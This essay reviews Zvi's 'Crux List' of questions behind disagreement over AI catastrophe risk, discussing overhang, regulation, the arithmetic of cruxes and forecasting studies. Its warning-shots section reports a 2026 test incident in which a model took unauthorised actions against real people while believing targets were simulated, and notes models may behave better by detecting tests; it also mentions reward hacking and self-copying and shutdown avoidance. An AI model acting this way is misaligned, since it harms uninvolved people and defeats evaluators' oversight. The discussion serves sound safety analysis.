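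Another hope is that an aligned AI could help align its successors. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* says laboratories already train models to review transcripts and catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without really doing its task. One commenter objects that software is much easier to grade than conceptual alignment work, so AI might learn to build stronger AI before it learns to make that AI safe. Another replies that automated safety research has so far produced the stronger published results. Neither point is conclusive, because aligning superintelligent systems may require work unlike the research AI can already do.

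### Overhang

In 2023 people were trying to turn GPT-4 into an autonomous agent, mostly without success. Zvi asks whether they lacked only design knowledge that would spread to everyone once someone discovered it. If so, there was a large overhang of unused capability, and a model that passed its safety tests might become dangerous long after its release.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rated tasks by how long they take human professionals and measured the task length at which AI agents succeed half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months for six years. At the same rate, it would have grown 64-fold in the 42 months after Zvi published the list. If METR had overestimated the length by a factor of ten, agents would reach any given task length about two years later than the trend implies.

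This shows that agents improved quickly, but the trend mixes better base models with better scaffolding. Measuring the overhang in GPT-4 would mean keeping the base model fixed and improving only the software around it, so the question about overhang is only partly answered. Zvi also asked whether a model worthy of the name GPT-5 could become an AGI with the right scaffolding. By the reader's definition, OpenAI's agents were not yet AGI in late 2026, since people still did essential research.

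### Warning shots

For Zvi, a warning shot may be an AI failure that causes damage or one that would be deadly in a more capable system. He asks which kinds are likely, whether anyone would respond usefully, and whether people would keep changing the criteria so that no failure ever counted.

An incident in July 2026 fits the second description. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test, though it caused no real-world harm. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) counts such actions in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic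 uses in its general releases.

Those conditions make the incident easy to dismiss, as does the model's frequent reasoning that its targets were simulated. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that its reasons for believing this were invalid. In simulated repeats of the test, it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Rather than moving the goalposts, they recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

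Warning shots of this kind do happen, but it is only partly clear what follows from them. AISI strengthened its containment and monitoring, and it no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. These changes make another incident during testing less likely without making the models better aligned.

Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the models' behavior, or they may have become better at noticing tests. This matters for another of Zvi's questions, whether a lack of warning shots would be strong evidence of safety. If models behave well because they notice tests, a year of testing without warning shots would be weak evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

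### Regulation and the approach to AGI

Whether a warning leads to regulation depends partly on what the public fears. Zvi asks whether people will worry mainly about deepfakes and lost jobs or about extinction, whether the issue will become partisan, and how far fear of China will push governments to speed up AI development. A government could respond to public anger with rules that make everyday AI less useful but do nothing to slow development of the most powerful systems. Companies might also shape the rules to suit themselves.

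Most of his questions about international coordination concern limits on the computing power used for training. Such limits need surveillance, enforcement and the cooperation of chip companies, and they may not last. Suppose a limit allows only a sixteenth of the computing power that AGI requires. If better methods halve the requirement every year, the limit prevents AGI for four years. To work for longer, the limit must keep falling, which means monitoring users with less and less computing power.

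Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that if the big developers held back, this would only delay AGI, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* replies that training the most advanced models now takes far more computing power and a huge supply chain, so determined governments could delay AGI by more than two years. A commenter answers that someone in a small country could still build it eventually. Both may be right, in which case the value of a delay depends on what people do with it. It is still unclear whether governments have the will to impose one.

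Zvi asks whether laboratories would notice that AGI is close, whether they would announce or hide it, and whether they would go ahead because they expected someone else to. He also asks who might steal the system, and whether rivals would race the leading project, join it or try to shut it down.

Some of the people involved have publicly acknowledged the danger. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by companies and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI had described how AI was speeding up its research that same weekend.

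A laboratory may sincerely support regulation and still race without it. Suppose it thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% if everyone races, 18% if it alone stops, and 5% if everyone stops. By stopping alone, it would lose its position and reduce the risk by only two percentage points, while a rule that stopped everyone would reduce the risk by fifteen.

Cooperation with outside testers has been uneven too. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. These cases partly answer the question about openness, since leading developers have published warnings and investigated failures in public. But they cannot show what a laboratory would do if it believed it had an AGI and a few months' lead.

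## How readers responded, and whether so many questions can be cruxes

The list drew modest attention. It had 72 points and 19 comments in an archived LessWrong listing. The contest entry got 81 points, and another writer's post about AI values from the same day got 137 points and 85 comments.

Four of the 19 comments were about a broken link. Eleven were about definitions, starting with one from a reader who thought the list had to ask what intelligence is before anything else. Another reader narrowed this to a choice between direct optimisation, which searches for a good answer afresh each time, and amortised optimisation, which relies on what the system has already learned. A chess program that searches through thousands of moves does the first, and a player who recognises a position and knows the reply does the second. The choice could matter for p(doom), since a system that searches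 might find plans unlike anything in its training.

A third reader thought people should leave intelligence loosely defined until they understand it better, and compared precise definitions to the elaborate theories of fire that chemists held before they knew what fire was. But this reader wanted a clearer definition of AGI. Some people on LessWrong used the term for a machine that can reason about many kinds of problem and learn new things, which GPT-4 nearly was already. Others used it for a machine that could wipe out humanity. The complaint is fair, because the meaning of "AGI" can change a person's p(doom) just as the meaning of "doom" can.

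On Substack, a reader added 14 questions about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. One was how hard it is to find a component's main function, and another was how hard it is to prove that the component does nothing else. The proof matters more for safety, because a component with an obvious, harmless function could also have a hidden one. The same reader offered to run a survey using software that collects people's agreement and disagreement. A survey could have shown where people's answers differ, but not which answers their p(doom) depends on.

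One LessWrong reader, who had also entered the contest, considered answering at least all the main questions with "yes", "no" or "it depends", but doubted that some of them were important cruxes. The reply, apparently from Zvi, conceded that many were probably not crucial to the overall picture, but they still met his rule for including a question.

In his introduction, Zvi wrote that he hoped to keep expanding the list if it proved useful enough. That sentence was still in the Substack version in April 2026, but he seems never to have expanded the list. He also left it out when he chose his best AI posts for new subscribers in 2023, and again when he updated the selection in 2026. The 2023 selection included *On AGI Ruin*, so he did not leave the list out because of its subject. The list inspired at least one later work, a taxonomy of arguments against AI risk whose author credited it.

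### "Is anything a crux?"

One reader asked, "If everything is a crux, is anything a crux?" Zvi answered that in general nothing is, and that this was one of his main points. He wrote the list partly to show that settling any single issue would not resolve a large share of the debate.

His answer makes sense because a question can change one person's mind without ending a disagreement between two people. Let C be a disputed claim, such as that takeoff will be fast, and let D be catastrophe. A person's p(doom) is then:

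P(D) = P(C) × P(D|C) + P(not C) × P(D|not C)

Here are invented numbers for two people:

| Person | Chance of fast takeoff | Chance of catastrophe if fast | Chance of catastrophe if not | p(doom) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 90% | 30% | 72% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |

Takeoff speed is a crux for both of them. Learning that takeoff will be fast would move A's p(doom) to 90% and B's to 30%, while learning that it will be slow would move them to 30% and 5%. But if A persuades B that the chance of a fast takeoff is 70%, B's p(doom) rises only to 22.5%, which closes about a fifth of the 62-point gap between them.

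Persuading A narrows the gap more than persuading B, because takeoff speed matters more to A's estimate than to B's. If A accepts B's 20%, A's p(doom) falls to 42%, which closes nearly half the gap. They remain 32 points apart because they still disagree about how dangerous each kind of takeoff would be.

One crux would settle the disagreement between A and B if they disagreed only about takeoff. Suppose both put the chance of catastrophe at 90% after a fast takeoff and 5% otherwise. A's p(doom) would be 64.5% and B's would be 22%, but the two would match if A and B agreed on the chance of a fast takeoff. So a crux is decisive when people disagree about whether it is true but agree on its consequences and think they are large.

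Such agreement is hard to find, because what follows from a fast takeoff depends on other questions in the list, such as whether alignment must work on the first try and whether anyone could shut an AGI down. If A and B disagree about those too, settling takeoff speed only shifts their argument to those questions. The arithmetic shows that Zvi's thesis is coherent, but only evidence about real people can show whether their beliefs fit it.

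### A minimum size for cruxes

Zvi doesn't require a question to have a minimum effect to be included. Englander, who asked LessWrong readers for their cruxes in 2024, counted a claim only if a person gave it a 5% to 95% chance of being true and their p(doom) would shift by at least five percentage points depending on the answer. Claims that fell short separately could still count in combination.

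Even this leaves room for a long list, provided that most of the cruxes are small. Variance, a measure of uncertainty, is p(1 − p) for an event with probability p, so a p(doom) of 20% has a variance of 0.16. If a claim has even odds, and p(doom) differs by d depending on whether the claim is true, the claim accounts for d²/4 of that variance. Independent claims together can't account for more than the total, so someone with that p(doom) can have at most 256 independent even-odds cruxes that each make a difference of five percentage points, but at most four that each make a difference of 40.

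The threshold works badly for people who think the risk is tiny. If a claim has at least a 5% chance of being true and would put someone's p(doom) at 5% or more, their p(doom) must already be at least 0.25%. Anyone whose estimate is lower has no cruxes by this definition, even if some discovery would multiply it by ten.

Five readers gave Englander substantive answers. One wrote that listing all their alignment cruxes would take many hours. Another listed six claims, each with 75% to 95% confidence, and described what would change if they were false. A third thought many people give a low p(doom) because they consider only the first few years after AGI.

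These three all mentioned how training would shape an AI's behaviour, which suggests a shared concern, but they asked different questions about it. One asked whether developers would extend the training data in steps that people can check. Another asked whether the strongest models would keep coming from something like predicting text. The third asked whether developers would rely on reinforcement learning (training with rewards) to align AI.

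### What follows from not knowing

On 1 June 2023, the day after the list appeared, Logan Zoellner posted a short reply on LessWrong, *Re: The Crux List*, which got 11 points and no comments. Zoellner tried to work out what a reader should conclude from so many open questions.

Zoellner's premise is that p(doom) depends on many details of the universe, most of which can't be known in advance. The post adds five, including whether AI favours attackers, whether it concentrates power, and whether the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. Zoellner then finds opposite answers reassuring, apparently as a joke. If only a few large companies can train powerful AI, a lone madman can't endanger everyone, and if anyone can run it at home, power stays spread out.

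Zoellner concludes from this premise that nobody should hold an extremely high or low p(doom), that the precautionary principle is somewhat less compelling, and that people with hands-on experience of AI deserve extra deference.

The argument against extreme estimates works for anyone who agrees that the answers matter a lot. If a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and p(doom) would be 10% in one case and 90% in the other, then p(doom) today is 50%. But someone whose p(doom) is 99% expects catastrophe whatever the answers are. People can also be confident of an outcome without knowing the details. Someone with one lottery ticket doesn't know the winning numbers but can still be almost sure of losing.

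Whether AI risk resembles the lottery depends on how the unknowns combine. Zvi asks whether people who warn of danger have to describe a particular scenario, and whether a sceptic may then multiply the probabilities of its steps. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives an example of each kind of model. Joseph Carlsmith models catastrophe as requiring all of six conditions, while Nate Soares models it as something that any of several conditions could cause.

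If catastrophe requires six conditions, and each has a 60% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of catastrophe is about 5%. If any one of six independent dangers is enough to cause it, and each has a 20% chance, the chance is about 74%. Multiplying can also support pessimism, because if survival requires six things to go right, with a 60% chance each, the chance of survival is about 5%. A sceptic who multiplies the steps of one scenario gets the chance of that scenario only, and other routes to catastrophe add to the total risk.

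Zvi also asks what to assume when no particular scenario is convincing. One could assume that things will work out, because humanity has survived so far, or that they will go badly, because most possible arrangements of atoms contain no people. Zoellner's unknowns give no reason to prefer either assumption.

A better response to ignorance may be to give a range of probabilities. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. Suppose one face has a star, two don't, and you know nothing about the other three. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. CSET argues that methods of this kind suit AI risk, where ignorance matters more than randomness. Zoellner's unknowns would then widen a person's range without forcing the estimate towards the middle.

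Zoellner's point about precaution holds for some actions. It is hard to tell, for instance, whether research on AI consciousness, the post's example, makes catastrophe more or less likely. But keeping a model off the internet while testing it for dangerous skills looks safer under almost any answers to the list's questions. When people can't tell which action is safer, they have no more reason to go ahead than to stop.

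The case for deferring to practitioners conflicts with the premise that the important details are unknowable in advance, since practitioners wouldn't know them either. Experience helps with questions about present systems, such as how much a model could improve with better scaffolding, but much less with whether governments will cooperate or whether a voluntary extinction would be a catastrophe.

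Zvi asks whether it is acceptable to disagree with experts, but the experts disagree with each other, so a person who wants to defer still has to decide which ones to trust. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites P(doom) estimates from two prominent AI researchers: 99% from Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun. In its survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to learn them.

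### Measuring the disagreement

The best evidence on the thesis comes from a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with funding from Open Philanthropy. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks, and its main activities ended on the day Zvi published the list. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, and the other two were domain experts.

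The institute had already run a larger tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion there did not materially change either side's views. Critics suspected that the participants hadn't understood each other. So in the new study the institute arranged one-on-one calls and asked participants to summarise the other side's arguments, which they did well.

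Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptics and the worried participants still barely converged. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and went from a 0.10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 to 0.12%. The median worried participant went from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the political response to AI.

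The median sceptic's forecast was 0.12%, so no question could be a crux for them by Englander's definition. Rosenberg and colleagues instead measured how much the answer to a question would change a person's forecast on average, taking into account how likely each answer was. They used a logarithmic scale, which gives weight to small changes in very low forecasts.

The researchers and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into 33 quick forecasting questions and four longer ones, nearly all about events by 2030. Here are some of the median answers:

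| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: worried / sceptics | p(doom) if it happens: worried / sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find that leading models can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their p(doom) | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
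| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the question about evaluators would bring the two sides closer than any other. On average, its answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. If the evaluators did find these abilities, the median sceptic's p(doom) would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. As with A and B, the two sides disagree about both whether the event will happen and what would follow if it did.

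The two groups also had different cruxes, with no overlap between their top five questions. For each group, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the median sceptic wouldn't change their view at all. Some familiar topics were uninformative for the median person in either group, including near-term economic growth and Zvi's question of whether AI will become a partisan issue.

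All this fits Zvi's thesis, but other stubborn disputes might look the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. The institute doesn't know whether debates on other subjects would give similar results. It also didn't ask how the cruxes overlap, so nobody can add up their effects to see how much of the gap 20 of them would close. Since nearly all the questions had to resolve by 2030, the study provides little evidence about cruxes that would take longer to settle.

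Some of the results suggest that the disagreement is over fewer questions. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

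Much of the gap may therefore reflect disagreement about timing. But the thousand-year question also counted less extreme outcomes, such as the loss of half the human population, and this broader definition may be part of the reason the two groups came closer.

The groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. Sceptics told Rosenberg and colleagues that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the worried group argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. These disagreements are on Zvi's list, as questions about the burden of proof and multiplying steps. If people's answers to those questions drive their answers to the rest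 of the list, the debate centres on fewer questions than he thought, though they are about how to reason and would be hard to settle with a forecast.

The study could not measure disagreement about what counts as doom, because everyone had to define it narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A commenter on the institute's summary objected to this focus, estimating that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI.

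*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, also found that the disagreement was mainly about causes and predictions rather than morals. But people can argue at length about whether a catastrophe will happen without saying which futures they would count as one, so Zvi's opening questions may matter more than either study suggests.

Later results have not shown whether superforecasters or experts are the better guide. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 short-term questions from the earlier tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that the two groups had done about equally well and that both had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The institute's *What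 did forecasters get right and wrong* discusses the questions that resolve in 2030, which could show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years also hold different views on long-term risk.
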